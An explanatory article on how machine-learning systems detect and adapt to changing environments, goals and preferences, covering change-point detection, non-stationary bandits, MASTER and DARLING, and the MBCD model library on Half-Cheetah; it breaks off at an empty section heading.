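# How AI systems detect and adapt to changing situations, goals and preferences

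## What can change, and what a system can do about it

Machine-learning systems learn their behaviour from data that come from a particular period, place and group of users. The usual methods for building them assume that conditions in use will match those that produced the data. When they don't, predictions get worse and actions fail to achieve their purpose, often without any error message. Researchers have long studied this problem under separate names. Those who build predictors call it "concept drift", those who build systems that learn by trial and error call it "non-stationarity", and those who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, call it "changing preferences". In all of these fields, the system has to detect that something has changed and then respond.

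Suppose a delivery robot does one household's grocery shopping. Each morning it receives a list, drives to a supermarket, picks the goods off the shelves and brings them home. Its behaviour follows a policy, a rule that says which action to take in each state, such as turning left at a certain corner or taking soy milk if the oat milk has run out. Its engineers express the goal as a reward function, a numerical score that the learning system tries to maximize. For example, the robot might earn 10 points for a complete delivery and lose one for every five minutes on the road. Reinforcement learning searches by trial and error for a policy that earns many points. Padakandla (2020), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Dynamically Varying Environments*, points out that such a system receives no examples of correct behaviour, only feedback on the actions it tries.

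A situation is a period during which the world's rules, the goal and the user's preferences all stay fixed. A change point is the moment when one situation ends and another begins. Padakandla describes situation k by P_k(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R_k(s, a), the reward for taking action a in state s. At a change point, P, R or both change. The proofs that standard reinforcement-learning methods converge to the best policy assume that P and R never change.

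Regret measures what a system loses by failing to adapt. Say the robot's usual route crosses a bridge, takes ten minutes and earns 8 points. Then roadworks start on the bridge. The same route now takes 25 minutes and earns 5, while a path through the park takes 15 minutes and would earn 7. Regret adds up the shortfall over all trips:

regret = sum over trips of (reward of the best available action − reward earned)

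A robot that keeps using the bridge adds 2 points of regret per trip. The roadworks also take away one point that no policy could save, but regret leaves that point out because it compares the robot with the best policy for the current situation. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, call this measure "dynamic regret" and prefer it to regret against a fixed baseline, which can make a system look better merely because its environment changed. The detection delay is the time between the change point and the system's detecting it, and every trip in that period adds regret. A false alarm is a report of a change that did not happen.

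### The world, the goal and the person

Some changes happen in the world. In winter, a robot's camera records dark streets and snow, though a stop sign still means stop. If a bakery adds nuts to a loaf but keeps the old wrapper, the camera records the same picture as before, but the loaf is now dangerous to a customer with an allergy. Both are cases of distribution shift, a difference between the data behind a system and the data it now meets. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) separates a change in p(X), the mix of inputs, from a change in p(y | X), the link between an input and its right answer. Monitoring the inputs is enough to detect the snow, but detecting the nuts is harder because someone normally has to supply the right answers.

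A change in the world can be even harder to detect than that. Such cases are easy to construct, and *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, a 2026 paper on robots and other controlled systems, is a good guide only if they are possible.

If a household robot's brakes weaken only on steep slopes and its daily route is flat, its sensor readings don't change until it is sent to a shop on a hill. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (2026) is about changes like this, which have no observable effect under the policy in use, so only a targeted test can reveal them.

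A goal can change while the world stays the same. The household used to want the fastest delivery and now wants the cheapest. The streets, the shelves and the list look the same, but the robot should now go to a different supermarket. Its record of past trips now misleads it, because the trips that scored best have become examples of what to avoid. Such records are stale evidence, meaning data or instructions that were valid before a change and now mislead.

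Preferences can change while the stated goal stays the same. One member of the household gradually stops eating meat, but the goal on the list is still "something for dinner". Run and Ding put goals and preferences in one category because both are represented in the reward function. In practice, they leave different evidence. A person sets a goal at a particular moment and can announce a new one, but even the person may be unable to say when preference drift, a change over time in what they want, occurred. An assistant that infers its user's preferences once and then treats them as fixed will fit that user less and less well, a problem that *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends from individuals to whole societies.

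A system that detects a new preference must still decide what to do about it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks an assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food for the sake of her health, and later tells it to ignore that and order fast food. Her order is clear, but it conflicts with an instruction she gave for exactly this situation. A single fixed reward function can't represent both her earlier and later preferences, because they would score the same delivery differently.

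### Sudden, gradual and recurring change

Changes also differ in how they unfold. The three main patterns are sudden, gradual and recurring change. *When to Retrain* (2026) gives an everyday example of each: a type of fraud that changes overnight, user preferences that shift over weeks, and the alternation of weekdays and weekends. For the grocery robot, the roadworks are sudden, the household's move away from meat is gradual, and the Saturday crowds in the supermarket recur.

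Gradual change usually means that the old and new patterns are both present for a while, as the new one becomes more frequent. In March one dinner in seven is meatless, and by June six in seven are. Cerqueira and colleagues distinguish this from incremental change, in which a single pattern shifts continuously with no clear before and after, as when tyre wear lengthens the robot's braking distance a little every week.

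The pattern of change affects how useful old data are. After a sudden change, the robot should drop its old travel times quickly. Under gradual change, it should favour recent data but keep the rest, since recent data are few and noisy. Under recurring change, last Saturday's data are a better guide to this Saturday than Friday's are. Run and Ding conclude that evidence cannot be judged valid or invalid by its age alone. Using only recent data can work well when change runs in one direction, and keeping everything can work well when old conditions return, but neither is a general solution.

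It also matters whether anyone announces the change. If the city sends a notice about the bridge, the robot only has to read it and work out what follows. *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (2026) covers announced changes of this kind, where the new rule is available in full. Without a notice, the system has to infer the change from its effects.

### Signs that something has changed

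Prediction errors are the most widely used sign of change. For example, the robot expects to cross the bridge in two minutes but takes seventeen. According to Cerqueira and colleagues, most detection methods monitor a model's error rate and raise an alarm when it worsens significantly. This works when the system soon learns the correct answer, as it does with travel times. But it may not learn whether the substitute cheese was acceptable until a week later, if ever. Engineers then have to monitor something else, such as the mix of inputs or of the model's own answers.

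A system can look for harmful changes without being given the right answers by measuring how often several models disagree. Suppose the robot runs several programs for recognizing vegetables, all accurate on the usual stock. Faced with an unfamiliar squash, they give different answers. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) compares the rate of disagreement on new data with the rate on familiar data. The method is meant to raise an alarm only when a shift does harm, and many shifts do not. New lamps in the supermarket, for example, may alter every photograph without making any answer wrong.

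Falling reward is direct evidence that something is wrong, but poor evidence of the cause, because roadworks, a weak battery and a customer who no longer likes fish all lower the score. Reward can also hold steady through a change that matters. If a new footbridge cuts the trip from ten minutes to five, the old route still earns 8 points, but the best route now earns 9. Regret then grows by one point per trip, and the robot can't detect this from its own scores.

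People's behaviour can reveal a goal that the system has no way to represent. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a household robot arm carrying a cup. A person keeps pushing the arm down towards the table, but the robot's model does not include distance from the table among the things a person might care about. An ordinary learning method would pick the known goal that best fits the pushes, even if the fit is poor. Bobu and colleagues have the robot estimate how well each known goal explains the pushes. If they all explain them poorly, the list of goals is probably missing something. The grocery robot would face the same problem if its customer began to repack every bag to cut plastic waste, and its model covered only price, speed and freshness. The paper acknowledges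 that a system may still explain an odd push well enough with a goal it already has and treat the rest as noise, and that a richer list of goals makes this more likely.

Even an explicit correction from a user, which looks like the clearest sign of change, can be ambiguous. A customer who sends back the olives may have changed her taste, pressed the wrong button or had guests. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked more than 400 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some of the pairs in later sessions. On average, people changed their answer to the same question 6 to 20 percent of the time. Some participants had simplified their way of deciding, while others seemed to vary at random, perhaps with attention or the time of day. An AI system should follow a considered change of mind and ignore one caused by fatigue,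 but it cannot tell them apart from a single reversed answer. Choosing between patients is harder than choosing olives, so the figures do not apply to shopping, but a shopping system has the same difficulty interpreting a reversed choice. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, describe the usual remedy for statistical detectors, which is to count a new pattern as a change only after it has persisted for some time. This reduces false alarms but delays detection.

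### Chance and lack of knowledge

All these signs can appear when nothing has changed, because the world is partly random. Uncertainty from chance is called "aleatoric", and uncertainty from lack of knowledge is called "epistemic". Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with a coin toss and the Swahili word "kichwa". Someone who speaks no Swahili may be as unsure whether the word means head or tail as whether the coin will land heads or tails. They can look up the word in a dictionary, but they have no way to find out in advance how the coin will land.

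The robot's uncertainty about the wait at a traffic light comes mostly from chance, while its uncertainty about the layout of a newly opened supermarket comes mostly from lack of knowledge. The distinction matters when a system can delay a decision or gather information first. Touring the supermarket once is worth the robot's time, but it would gain too little from studying the traffic light a tenth time. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) notes that adding a few well-chosen examples to the text read by a language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants, can reduce the model's lack of knowledge.

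Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that whether more data removes epistemic uncertainty depends on where the data come from, although textbooks often define it as the part that more data will remove. In his construction, a hidden bit, 0 or 1, decides the answer at place B, and all the data come from place A, where the answers are coin flips unrelated to the bit. Even a million observations at A don't reduce the uncertainty about B, but one observation at B removes it. The grocery robot is in the same position once it gives up the bridge for the park. It can't learn that the roadworks have ended from any number of trips through the park, but it could from one trip over the bridge. A system that always takes the action it currently rates best can therefore stay ignorant indefinitely while its regret grows.

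Young's argument also limits what we can learn from disagreement among models. Models trained the same way can give the same answer about a place where none of them has data, and their agreement then reflects their training rather than knowledge. A single model's stated confidence is no more reliable, since Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that trained image classifiers often fail on particular images while reporting high certainty.

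### Ways to respond

A system can adapt only when it detects a sign of change, or it can adapt all the time. Khan and Sadaoui call the first approach active and the second passive. An active system saves computation but may miss a change. A passive system handles slow drift well but uses computation on constant updates, even when nothing has changed. Either approach allows several responses to change.

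Switching replaces the model in use with another from a model library, a stored set of models each suited to one situation. It requires no further training. The robot could keep one set of travel times for weekdays and another for Saturdays.

An online update uses data that arrive during operation to change a model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. After each trip, the robot would shift its estimate for the bridge a little towards the time it just measured.

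A system can adapt through its context window without changing its parameters. The context window is the text or history the model reads before it acts, so a note that the bridge has roadworks can change the next decision immediately. Old notes stay in the window unless something removes them, and they can become out of date.

A system forecasts so that it can act before a change happens. If the household has ordered a little less meat every week, the robot can plan for next week's likely order instead of repeating last week's.

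Asking a person is often the quickest way for a system to learn what it doesn't know, especially about goals and preferences, which it can't measure directly in its surroundings. A customer can answer "Do you still want the fastest delivery?" in a few seconds, but being asked every morning would bother her more than an occasional wrong delivery. A system that asks therefore also needs a way to judge when its uncertainty justifies the interruption.

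## How fast a change can be detected: choices with shifting rewards

The bandit problem, named after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit", reduces a changing world to repeated choice among a few options. In each round, a learner picks one option and receives a reward, which varies by chance around an average the learner doesn't know. It gets no information about the other options. The grocery robot would face a bandit problem if it could shop at any of five supermarkets and received a score after each trip. The problem has no sequence of states, so only the average reward of each option can change. In the version discussed here, those averages shift at unknown times, so the best supermarket in March may not be the best in June.

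Because the problem is so bare, it is possible to calculate how long detection must take and how much regret the delay causes.

### Adding up weak evidence

Suppose the robot always shops at the same supermarket, and one day its average score falls. A single bad trip proves little, so a detector has to add up weak evidence from many trips. The standard method is CUSUM ("cumulative sum"). *Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning via Online High-Confidence Change-Point Detection* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2021) explains its theory and uses a variant in a simulated robot that keeps one model for each situation.

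Let p₀ be the probability distribution of rewards before the change and p₁ the distribution after it. The log-likelihood ratio of the reward x(t) received at step t is

ℓ(t) = log( p₁(x(t)) / p₀(x(t)) )

It is positive when the reward is more probable under the new distribution and negative when it is more probable under the old one. If the rewards are independent, their probabilities multiply and the logarithms add, so the evidence for a change at step k is the sum of ℓ from k until now. Nobody knows k, so the detector uses whichever k gives the largest sum. A short recursion does this without a search:

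W(t) = max(0, W(t−1) + ℓ(t)), starting from W(0) = 0

Without the floor at zero, a thousand ordinary trips would build up a large negative total, and the evidence after the change would first have to cancel it. The detector raises an alarm when W exceeds a threshold h.

The choice of h sets the false-alarm rate α, which is one divided by the average time to a false alarm when nothing changes. Alegre and colleagues credit the statistician Lorden with proving that h = |log α| keeps the rate at or below α. This works because, while nothing has changed, the ratio p₁/p₀ averages 1, and so does the product of many such ratios. The chance that such a product ever reaches 1/α is at most α. Each time W falls back to zero, the product starts over, so it takes at least 1/α starts, on average, to reach a false alarm.

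After the change, ℓ has a positive average, the Kullback-Leibler divergence of p₁ from p₀:

D(p₁ ‖ p₀) = average of log( p₁(x) / p₀(x) ) when x comes from p₁

The divergence measures how quickly data from p₁ reveal that they don't come from p₀. It is zero only if the two distributions are the same. Since W rises by about D per step, it reaches the threshold after about h/D steps:

detection delay ≈ |log α| / D(p₁ ‖ p₀)

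The approximation is good when α is small, and in that limit no detector with the same false-alarm rate has a shorter worst-case delay.

If rewards follow a bell curve with variance 1 and their average drops by δ, the log-likelihood ratio is δ times the distance by which the reward falls below the midpoint between the old and new averages. For example, if the average falls from 8 to 7, the midpoint is 7.5, and successive rewards of 7.9, 6.4, 7.8 and 6.1 take W to 0, 1.1, 0.8 and 2.2. After the change, the average reward is δ/2 below the midpoint, so D = δ²/2. For α = 0.001, or one false alarm in 1,000 steps, h is 6.9.

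| Drop in average reward | Divergence D | Steps to detect (α = 0.001) | Reward lost by then | Steps to detect (α = 0.0001) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 14 | 14 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 55 | 28 | 74 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 345 | 69 | 461 |

The lost-reward column assumes that another supermarket still gives the old average reward. The smallest drop causes the largest total loss. Halving the drop halves the loss per trip but makes detection take four times as long, so the total loss doubles. In general, the total loss is 2h/δ.

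This holds only if the change lasts. If the next change comes after 100 steps, a drop of 0.2 can't reduce the total reward by more than 20, whether or not it is detected. For a situation that lasts n steps, the largest loss comes from a drop that the detector finds just before the situation ends. That drop has size √(2h/n) and loses √(2hn) in total, so over 1,000 steps a drop of about 0.12 loses about 118. Larger drops lose less because the detector finds them sooner, and smaller ones because they lose less reward at each step.

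The last column of the table shows how much detection slows when false alarms are rarer. Making them ten times rarer raises the threshold by 2.3 and lengthens every delay by a third. The longer delay is often worthwhile, since after a false alarm the robot throws away what it has learned and has to compare all five supermarkets again.

This form of CUSUM requires knowing both distributions in advance. A real system can estimate the old average from its records, but it rarely has any way to know the new one. The generalized likelihood ratio test needs neither average in advance. It compares the average reward before and after every possible change point and raises an alarm if any difference is too large to be likely by chance. With k old rewards, m new ones and a difference of δ between their averages, the evidence comes to about (km/(k+m)) · δ²/2. When k is large, this is about the same as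 the CUSUM value. With only ten old rewards and a drop of 1, the evidence never exceeds about 5, however long the new situation lasts, which is below even the threshold of 6.9. A change that follows too soon after the previous one can therefore go undetected permanently.

### Options the learner has stopped trying

The delay formula measures delay in observations, not days, so the robot may never detect an improvement at a supermarket it has stopped visiting, just as it may never detect the end of the roadworks on the bridge. Standard bandit algorithms make this more likely because they try inferior options less and less often, which works well when rewards are stable.

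The remedy is forced exploration, which means trying neglected options on a schedule even when they look inferior. Say supermarket B has been worse than A by 1, and then improves by 2, so it is now better by 1. The divergence for a shift of 2 is 2, and about 3.5 visits to B are enough to detect it. If the robot visits B every m-th round, detection takes about 3.5m rounds and loses about 3.5m in reward. Each visit also loses 1 while B is worse, so visiting more often shortens the delay but loses more reward before the change. If B improves after 10,000 rounds, the schedule that loses the least reward is a visit every 54 rounds, which loses about 186 in visits before the change and another 186 in detection delay.

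*Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a general method. It takes any bandit algorithm built for a stable environment, adds a schedule of forced trials, and applies a change detector, such as the generalized likelihood ratio test, to the results. When the detector finds a change, everything restarts. The forced trials don't always need to cover every option. When rewards depend linearly on ten features of the options, ten well-chosen options out of a hundred are enough, because any change in the underlying rule alters the average reward of at least one of them. The proof assumes that changes are far enough apart for the detector to collect its samples, though the experiments don't enforce this.

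Their measurements show how long detection takes when the detector uses only forced trials. In runs of 50,000 rounds with about nine changes, a fixed rotation of trials detected 5.1 of them, after 1,624 rounds on average. A rule that gave extra trials to options whose records already showed signs of a change detected 6.3, after 1,030 rounds. Regret was practically the same, 3,055 against 3,083. The faster detection clearly reduced regret only in longer runs. Over a million rounds, it cut the average delay from 7,482 rounds to 3,288 and regret by 13 percent.

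### Forgetting instead of detecting

A system can also adapt without a detector, by forgetting old rewards. A sliding window averages only the last w rewards. Discounting keeps every reward but shrinks its weight by a constant factor each round. With a factor of 0.99, a reward from 100 rounds ago counts about a third as much as a new one. Some methods for updating a language model from its users' reactions discount old preference data in the same way. Forgetting causes no false alarms, and it also restarts exploration, because the evidence against a neglected option fades until the algorithm tries it again.

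But the window limits how precise the learner's estimates can become, even if nothing changes for years. An average of w rewards with variance 1 is typically off by about 1/√w, so over T rounds the noise adds about T/√w to the regret. After each change, the window contains outdated rewards for about w rounds, which adds about Lw over L situations. A window of about (T/L)^(2/3) rounds best balances the two, and the total regret then grows as L^(1/3)·T^(2/3).

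A learner that restarts at each change point can average rewards over each whole situation. Its error after n rounds is about 1/√n, which adds up to about 2√n over a situation of n rounds. Over L situations of equal length, the total grows as √(LT), where T is the total number of rounds. Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, give this as the best possible rate, even for a learner that knows L. Fixed windows, fixed discount factors and restarts at fixed intervals reach L^(1/3)·T^(2/3) at best. With a million rounds and ten situations, √(LT) is about 3,200 and L^(1/3)·T^(2/3) is about 21,500, leaving out constants, logarithms and the number of options.

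When rewards drift a little every round, researchers measure the total amount of change, Δ, rather than the number of changes, because every round contains a change. They take the largest shift in any option's average reward from each round to the next and add these up. Over T rounds, the best possible regret grows as Δ^(1/3)·T^(2/3), plus a √T term that matters only when there is hardly any drift. A learner that forgets old rewards can achieve this rate with a window suited to Δ, which balances the noise from having few observations against the error from using outdated ones. If average rewards drift at a constant speed, however, Δ grows in proportion to T, and so does regret, which means that no learner's average regret per round shrinks to zero.

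Detection can still do well under slow drift. Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues made the hidden parameters of three kinds of bandit drift at random and compared their detection method with a discounting method given the true amount of variation in advance. At the slowest drift, the discounting method had 7.3 times the regret of detection in one kind and 3.4 times in another. As the drift sped up, discounting overtook detection in two of the three. This is probably because slow drift is small compared with the noise over any short stretch, so the learner can treat the world as stable and restart when enough change has built up. Fast drift probably makes the learner's estimates wrong before the detector has enough evidence to raise an alarm.

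### The dispute over prior knowledge

Choosing the best window requires knowing L or Δ before the learner starts, and in practice nobody knows either. For simple bandits, specialized algorithms from 2019 had already come close to the best rates without that knowledge. Wei and Luo's method, MASTER, aims to do the same for nearly any problem. It wraps around an existing learning algorithm and treats it as a black box.

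MASTER runs many copies of the algorithm on overlapping schedules. It divides time into blocks, divides each block into slots of 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on, and randomly picks which slots get a fresh copy. In a block of 1,024 rounds, each of the 64 slots of length 16 gets a copy with a probability of about one in eight. One copy always runs for the whole block. At any moment, the running copy with the shortest slot makes the choices. A fresh copy has no history, so it tries every option again and can find out that a neglected one has improved. Short copies are meant to detect large changes quickly, and long ones to accumulate evidence of small changes.

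Two alarms can restart the whole procedure. Each copy produces an optimistic estimate of the best reward available. The improvement alarm goes off when a copy's rewards clearly exceed an earlier estimate, and the shortfall alarm goes off when rewards fall clearly below the estimates. Wei and Luo derived a regret bound for the procedure that grows as the smaller of √(LT) and Δ^(1/3)·T^(2/3), and the procedure does not need to know L or Δ. Their paper contains no experiments.

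Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2025), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, object that the alarms can't go off in any run of practical length. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so an average reward can't exceed an estimate, or fall short of it, by more than 1. But the proof requires the improvement alarm to wait for a gap of at least

54 · (log₂ T + 1) · log T / √T

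For 100,000 rounds this comes to about 35. It falls to 1 only at 1.24 billion rounds, the minimum number of rounds given by Gerogiannis and colleagues. The threshold of the shortfall alarm is a third as high, and by the same calculation its minimum is near 80 million. These are the most favourable cases. With the settings Wei and Luo propose for a bandit with two options, the minimum is 143 billion rounds. The regret bound has a similar defect. With its constants and logarithms written out, it exceeds T, the most any learner could lose, until T passes 4 × 10¹⁴.

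They also ran MASTER on bandits with five options, for up to 100,000 rounds and 4,000 runs per setting. It declared no changes in any setting, and its regret was close to that of an algorithm that restarts at random in one round out of twenty. On the same problems, with 101 evenly spaced changes of moderate size, two methods that used the generalized likelihood ratio test declared 69 and 83 changes on average. When each change lifted the worst option only slightly above the best, one of the two methods declared only about 22, as one would expect from a delay that grows with 1/δ².

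In these experiments, however, the detection methods without forced exploration had lower regret than the one with it, probably because their base algorithms restarted from scratch after each alarm and so kept trying all five options anyway. Forced trials should matter more with hundreds of options or long stable periods.

None of this contradicts a theorem about growth rates, which can be true even if the rate only becomes visible after 10¹⁴ rounds. But the same group has since reported an error in the proof itself, in the step that calculates how likely a copy is to start at a given time (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026, *DARLING*). MASTER draws its random schedule at the start of a block. The proof considers only cases in which no alarm has yet ended the block, but still uses the schedule's original odds. This condition changes the odds, because whether an alarm has ended the block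 depends on which copies ran. The group doubts that the proof can be easily repaired. Unless someone finds another proof, the rates for MASTER are unproven.

The replacement method, also called DARLING, covers full reinforcement learning, which involves states as well as choices. The learner works in episodes of a fixed number of steps. At regular intervals, the system runs a probing episode in which it acts at random and uses the results only to detect change, not to train the learner. For every combination of state, action and step, it keeps one record of rewards and another of which state came next, and it tests each record for a shift in its average. If any test detects a shift, the system resets the learner and all the records.

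This approach looks for changes in the world directly, while MASTER looks for violations of a performance guarantee. Direct monitoring can be slow because few episodes test any given action in any given state. If every fiftieth episode is a random probe, a probe reaches the affected state one time in ten, and there are four actions to choose from, then collecting the 14 observations needed to detect a drop of 1 takes about 28,000 episodes.

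Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than √(SAH³NT) for S states, A actions, H steps per episode, N changes and T episodes, and that DARLING matches this rate up to logarithmic factors. DARLING doesn't have to know the number of changes, but its guarantee assumes that random behaviour reaches every state often enough and that changes are far enough apart, which nobody can check in advance. In tests on ten simulated problems, each 50,000 episodes long and with up to 659 changes on average, it collected more reward than MASTER and every other method compared, although almost all the tests violated these assumptions. The evidence now favours direct detection over MASTER, but most of it comes from the group that designed DARLING.

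### When old situations return

A detector that restarts from nothing can't use what it learned earlier if an old situation comes back. Gafni, Iyengar and Zeevi (2026), in *Data Reuse in Non-Stationary Learning*, calculate how much a learner can gain by reusing old data. Their problem is simpler than a bandit because the learner has no options to choose from. It only predicts the next value of a noisy quantity whose average changes S times among M levels. Regret is the sum of the prediction errors.

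A learner that starts over after every change has regret that grows as √(ST), where S is the number of changes and T the number of rounds. If it could recognize each of the M reward levels perfectly and pool all the data from earlier visits to that level, regret would grow as √(MT). With a million rounds and 1,000 changes among four levels, these come to about 31,600 and 2,000. The second is much smaller because the learner has to estimate only four averages instead of about a thousand.

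Recognition is never perfect, partly because detection is delayed. When the average drops by 1, about 14 rewards arrive before the alarm, and the learner stores them with the old situation's rewards. In a stored block of 200 rewards, these 14 lower the average by 0.07. Pooling more blocks averages out random noise, but reusing a contaminated block repeats the same error.

Gafni and colleagues combine a change detector with two safeguards. Their method compares the average of the current data with that of every stored block and pools only compatible blocks. It also limits each block's total influence on predictions. Each time a block contributes to a pool of W observations, its exposure grows by 1/W, and the method retires the block when its total exposure reaches a cap. With a cap of 4 and pools of 1,000 observations, that happens after about 4,000 uses. Newer blocks from later visits to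 the same level then replace it. Gafni and colleagues construct a case in which the method loses the advantage of perfect reuse without the cap.

With the cap, regret grows as √(MT), up to logarithmic factors, as long as the number of changes is no larger than about √T. They also prove that this limit on the number of changes is unavoidable. Detecting each change adds a minimum amount of regret, proportional to a logarithm divided by the size of the jump, as in the CUSUM example. With too many changes, this added regret exceeds what reuse can save.

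In simulations with four levels, they estimated that regret grew as T^0.73 without reuse, T^0.49 with perfect reuse and T^0.54 with their method. When they contaminated the stored data more heavily, reuse helped up to a point and then did harm, and the best cap became smaller. On recordings from an electronic nose exposed to three concentrations of diacetyl, the method had lower regret than starting afresh, discounting data by age, or using a weighted mix of stored models.

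It is an open question whether the same gains are possible in a bandit problem. In a prediction problem, the learner receives data whatever it does, but a bandit learner has data only on the options it has tried. When an earlier situation returns, the bandit learner has to try some of those options again to recognize the situation.

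## A simulated robot that keeps one model for each situation

At every step, a walking robot can compare how its body moved with how a model predicted it would move. This gives it far more evidence than a bandit learner, which receives one noisy number per round. A system can therefore recognize a situation within a few steps, so it is practical to store a separate model and policy for each situation and return to them later. Model-Based RL Context Detection (MBCD), where RL is reinforcement learning and a "context" is a situation, is an early and clear example. Alegre and colleagues built it around the CUSUM statistic.

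Its main test is Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that runs in a vertical plane. The body has seven rigid links and six joints. At each step, the policy reads 17 numbers that describe the position and speed of the body and its joints, and sets a torque for each joint. The reward is

reward = −|speed − target speed| − 0.1 × (sum of squared torques)

so the robot earns most by holding the target speed with little effort. MBCD starts with one model and one policy. It has no information about how many situations there are or when they change.

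### The loop, step by step

For each situation, MBCD stores a record of the experience collected there, a model that predicts the next state and reward, and a policy. The model is an ensemble of five neural networks, each trained on a different random sample of the record. Given the current state and action, each network outputs a bell curve for the reward and for each of the 17 numbers that describe the next state. MBCD combines the five curves for each number into one. When the networks disagree, usually because they have little data, the combined curve is wider and a wrong prediction counts as weaker evidence.

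After every step, MBCD checks how probable each stored model made the result. It keeps a running statistic for each stored model k:

W_k ← max(0, W_k + log( p_k(result) / p_current(result) ))

W_k rises for as long as model k predicts better than the model in use.

One more statistic covers the possibility that no stored model fits. An unseen situation has no model yet, so MBCD invents a rival for the current one: a bell curve of the same width whose centre lies two standard deviations away from what really happened, in all 18 numbers. The rival is mediocre by design, and the current model loses to it only by predicting badly. If z is the current model's error on each number, measured in standard deviations, then

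log ratio = ½ · (sum of z² − 18 · 2²) = ½ · (sum of z² − 72)

While the model is right, z² averages 1, so its sum is about 18, the log ratio is about −27, and the statistic stays at zero. If a broken joint throws every prediction off by three standard deviations, the sum is 162 and the statistic grows by 45 per step.

If no statistic exceeds the threshold of 100, MBCD keeps using the current model. Otherwise, it switches to the candidate with the largest statistic and resets all the statistics to zero. If that candidate is a stored model, the robot goes back to that model and its policy without training. If it is the invented candidate, MBCD creates a new ensemble and an empty record, and copies the policy it was just using as the starting point for a new one.

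Between switches, the system retrains the current ensemble every 250 steps. It then uses the ensemble to simulate 100,000 single steps from recorded states, and trains the policy on both real and simulated experience. Because it retrains the ensemble only on the current record, data from a damaged body never overwrite what the system learned about a healthy one. Researchers call such overwriting "catastrophic forgetting".

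A newly created model predicts badly because it has little data, and its errors would otherwise register as another new situation. MBCD therefore ignores its change-detection statistics during a warm-up period after creating a model, and uses the disagreement among the five networks to decide when that period ends. A change during the warm-up goes undetected. Alegre and colleagues argue that every method must assume some limit on how fast situations change, because an adversary who can change them arbitrarily fast can defeat any method.

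By Lorden's rule, a threshold of 100 corresponds to one false alarm in about 10⁴³ steps. In the bandit example where the average reward drops by 1, that threshold would delay detection by 200 steps. The robot needs only a few steps because each one provides 18 fairly precise measurements. But Lorden's proof requires the exact distributions and MBCD has only learned approximations, so the false-alarm figure can't be taken literally. In practice, the high threshold leaves room for errors in the models.

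The formula for the invented rival also implies that a new goal is harder to detect than a new fault. A new target speed changes only the reward, which is one of the 18 numbers. The other 17 still add about 17 to the sum, so the statistic rises only if the reward prediction misses by more than seven standard deviations. Misses that large happen easily on Half-Cheetah, probably because speed and torque determine the reward almost exactly and the model's curve for it is narrow. With a noisy reward, such as a customer's rating, the same test could overlook a new goal for a long time.

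### Half-Cheetah in wind, with broken joints and at new speeds

In the main test, the robot faced a default situation, a headwind, a joint fault (a dead joint or one with its torque reversed) and a new target speed. Alegre and colleagues compared MBCD with two standard learning methods. MBPO, or model-based policy optimization, learns in much the same way as MBCD but uses one model and one policy for all situations. SAC, or soft actor-critic, learns a policy directly, without a model of the world.

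When a situation was new, MBCD did no better than MBPO, and the reward of both fell at each change. MBCD did better after about 160,000 steps, when earlier situations began to return. It then switched to the model for that situation within a few steps and earned close to the best possible reward, while MBPO still used one compromise for situations that needed different behaviour. SAC learned too slowly to do well in any situation.

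MBCD never created a model for the wind. The wind changed the robot's movements too little for the statistics to rise, so MBCD used the default model and policy in both situations and lost little reward in the long run. The number of models therefore depends on how much predictions differ between situations, not on how many situations the experimenters labeled. This saves training, but it hurts performance if a change that barely affects predictions has a large effect on reward.

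After a period of training, MBCD faced a harder test in which the situation changed every 25 steps. Its total reward stayed close to that of an "oracle", a program that had the best policy for every situation and was told immediately of every change. A five-step delay in detecting each change would have taken up a fifth of the time in each situation, so the detector must have reacted almost at once.

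Meta-learning is the main alternative to a library. It trains one model in advance on many sample situations so that it can adjust to a new one from a little recent data. Alegre and colleagues tested two such methods, one that adjusts the model's parameters and one that adjusts a network's internal memory. When a random joint failed every 100 steps, MBCD earned more reward than both, though its results varied more. In a simple maze with shifting walls and goals, they then introduced situations unlike any in the training phase. MBCD adapted after a short dip in performance, while the meta-learners did badly. The maze put the meta-learners at a disadvantage, because they assume that the reward function is known and fixed.

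Creating a new model can lower performance at first, an effect that these comparisons don't isolate. Yang (2026), in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, measured it on a simulated walker whose gravity suddenly doubled. The base system was DreamerV3, which learns a model of the world and trains its policy inside that model. One version kept its old data and trained as before, one restarted its model from scratch, as MBCD does, and one kept the model but discarded all but the latest 10,000 steps of data. Over the first 30,000 frames after the change, the restarted version had the lowest average return, 171, compared with 268 for the version that trained as before and 323 for the one that discarded old data. Over the next 60,000 frames, the restarted version's average rose to 441, close to the 459 of the version that discarded old data, while the version that trained as before averaged 256.

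But when gravity rose by only half, the version that kept all its data recovered to a return of about 900, while the version that discarded data reached only about 716. Much of the old experience was still valid. Yang also never restored normal gravity, which is when a stored model would be most useful. MBCD copies the old policy into each new situation but trains the new model from scratch. Yang's result suggests copying the model too, while keeping the original in the library.

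### Choosing by trying

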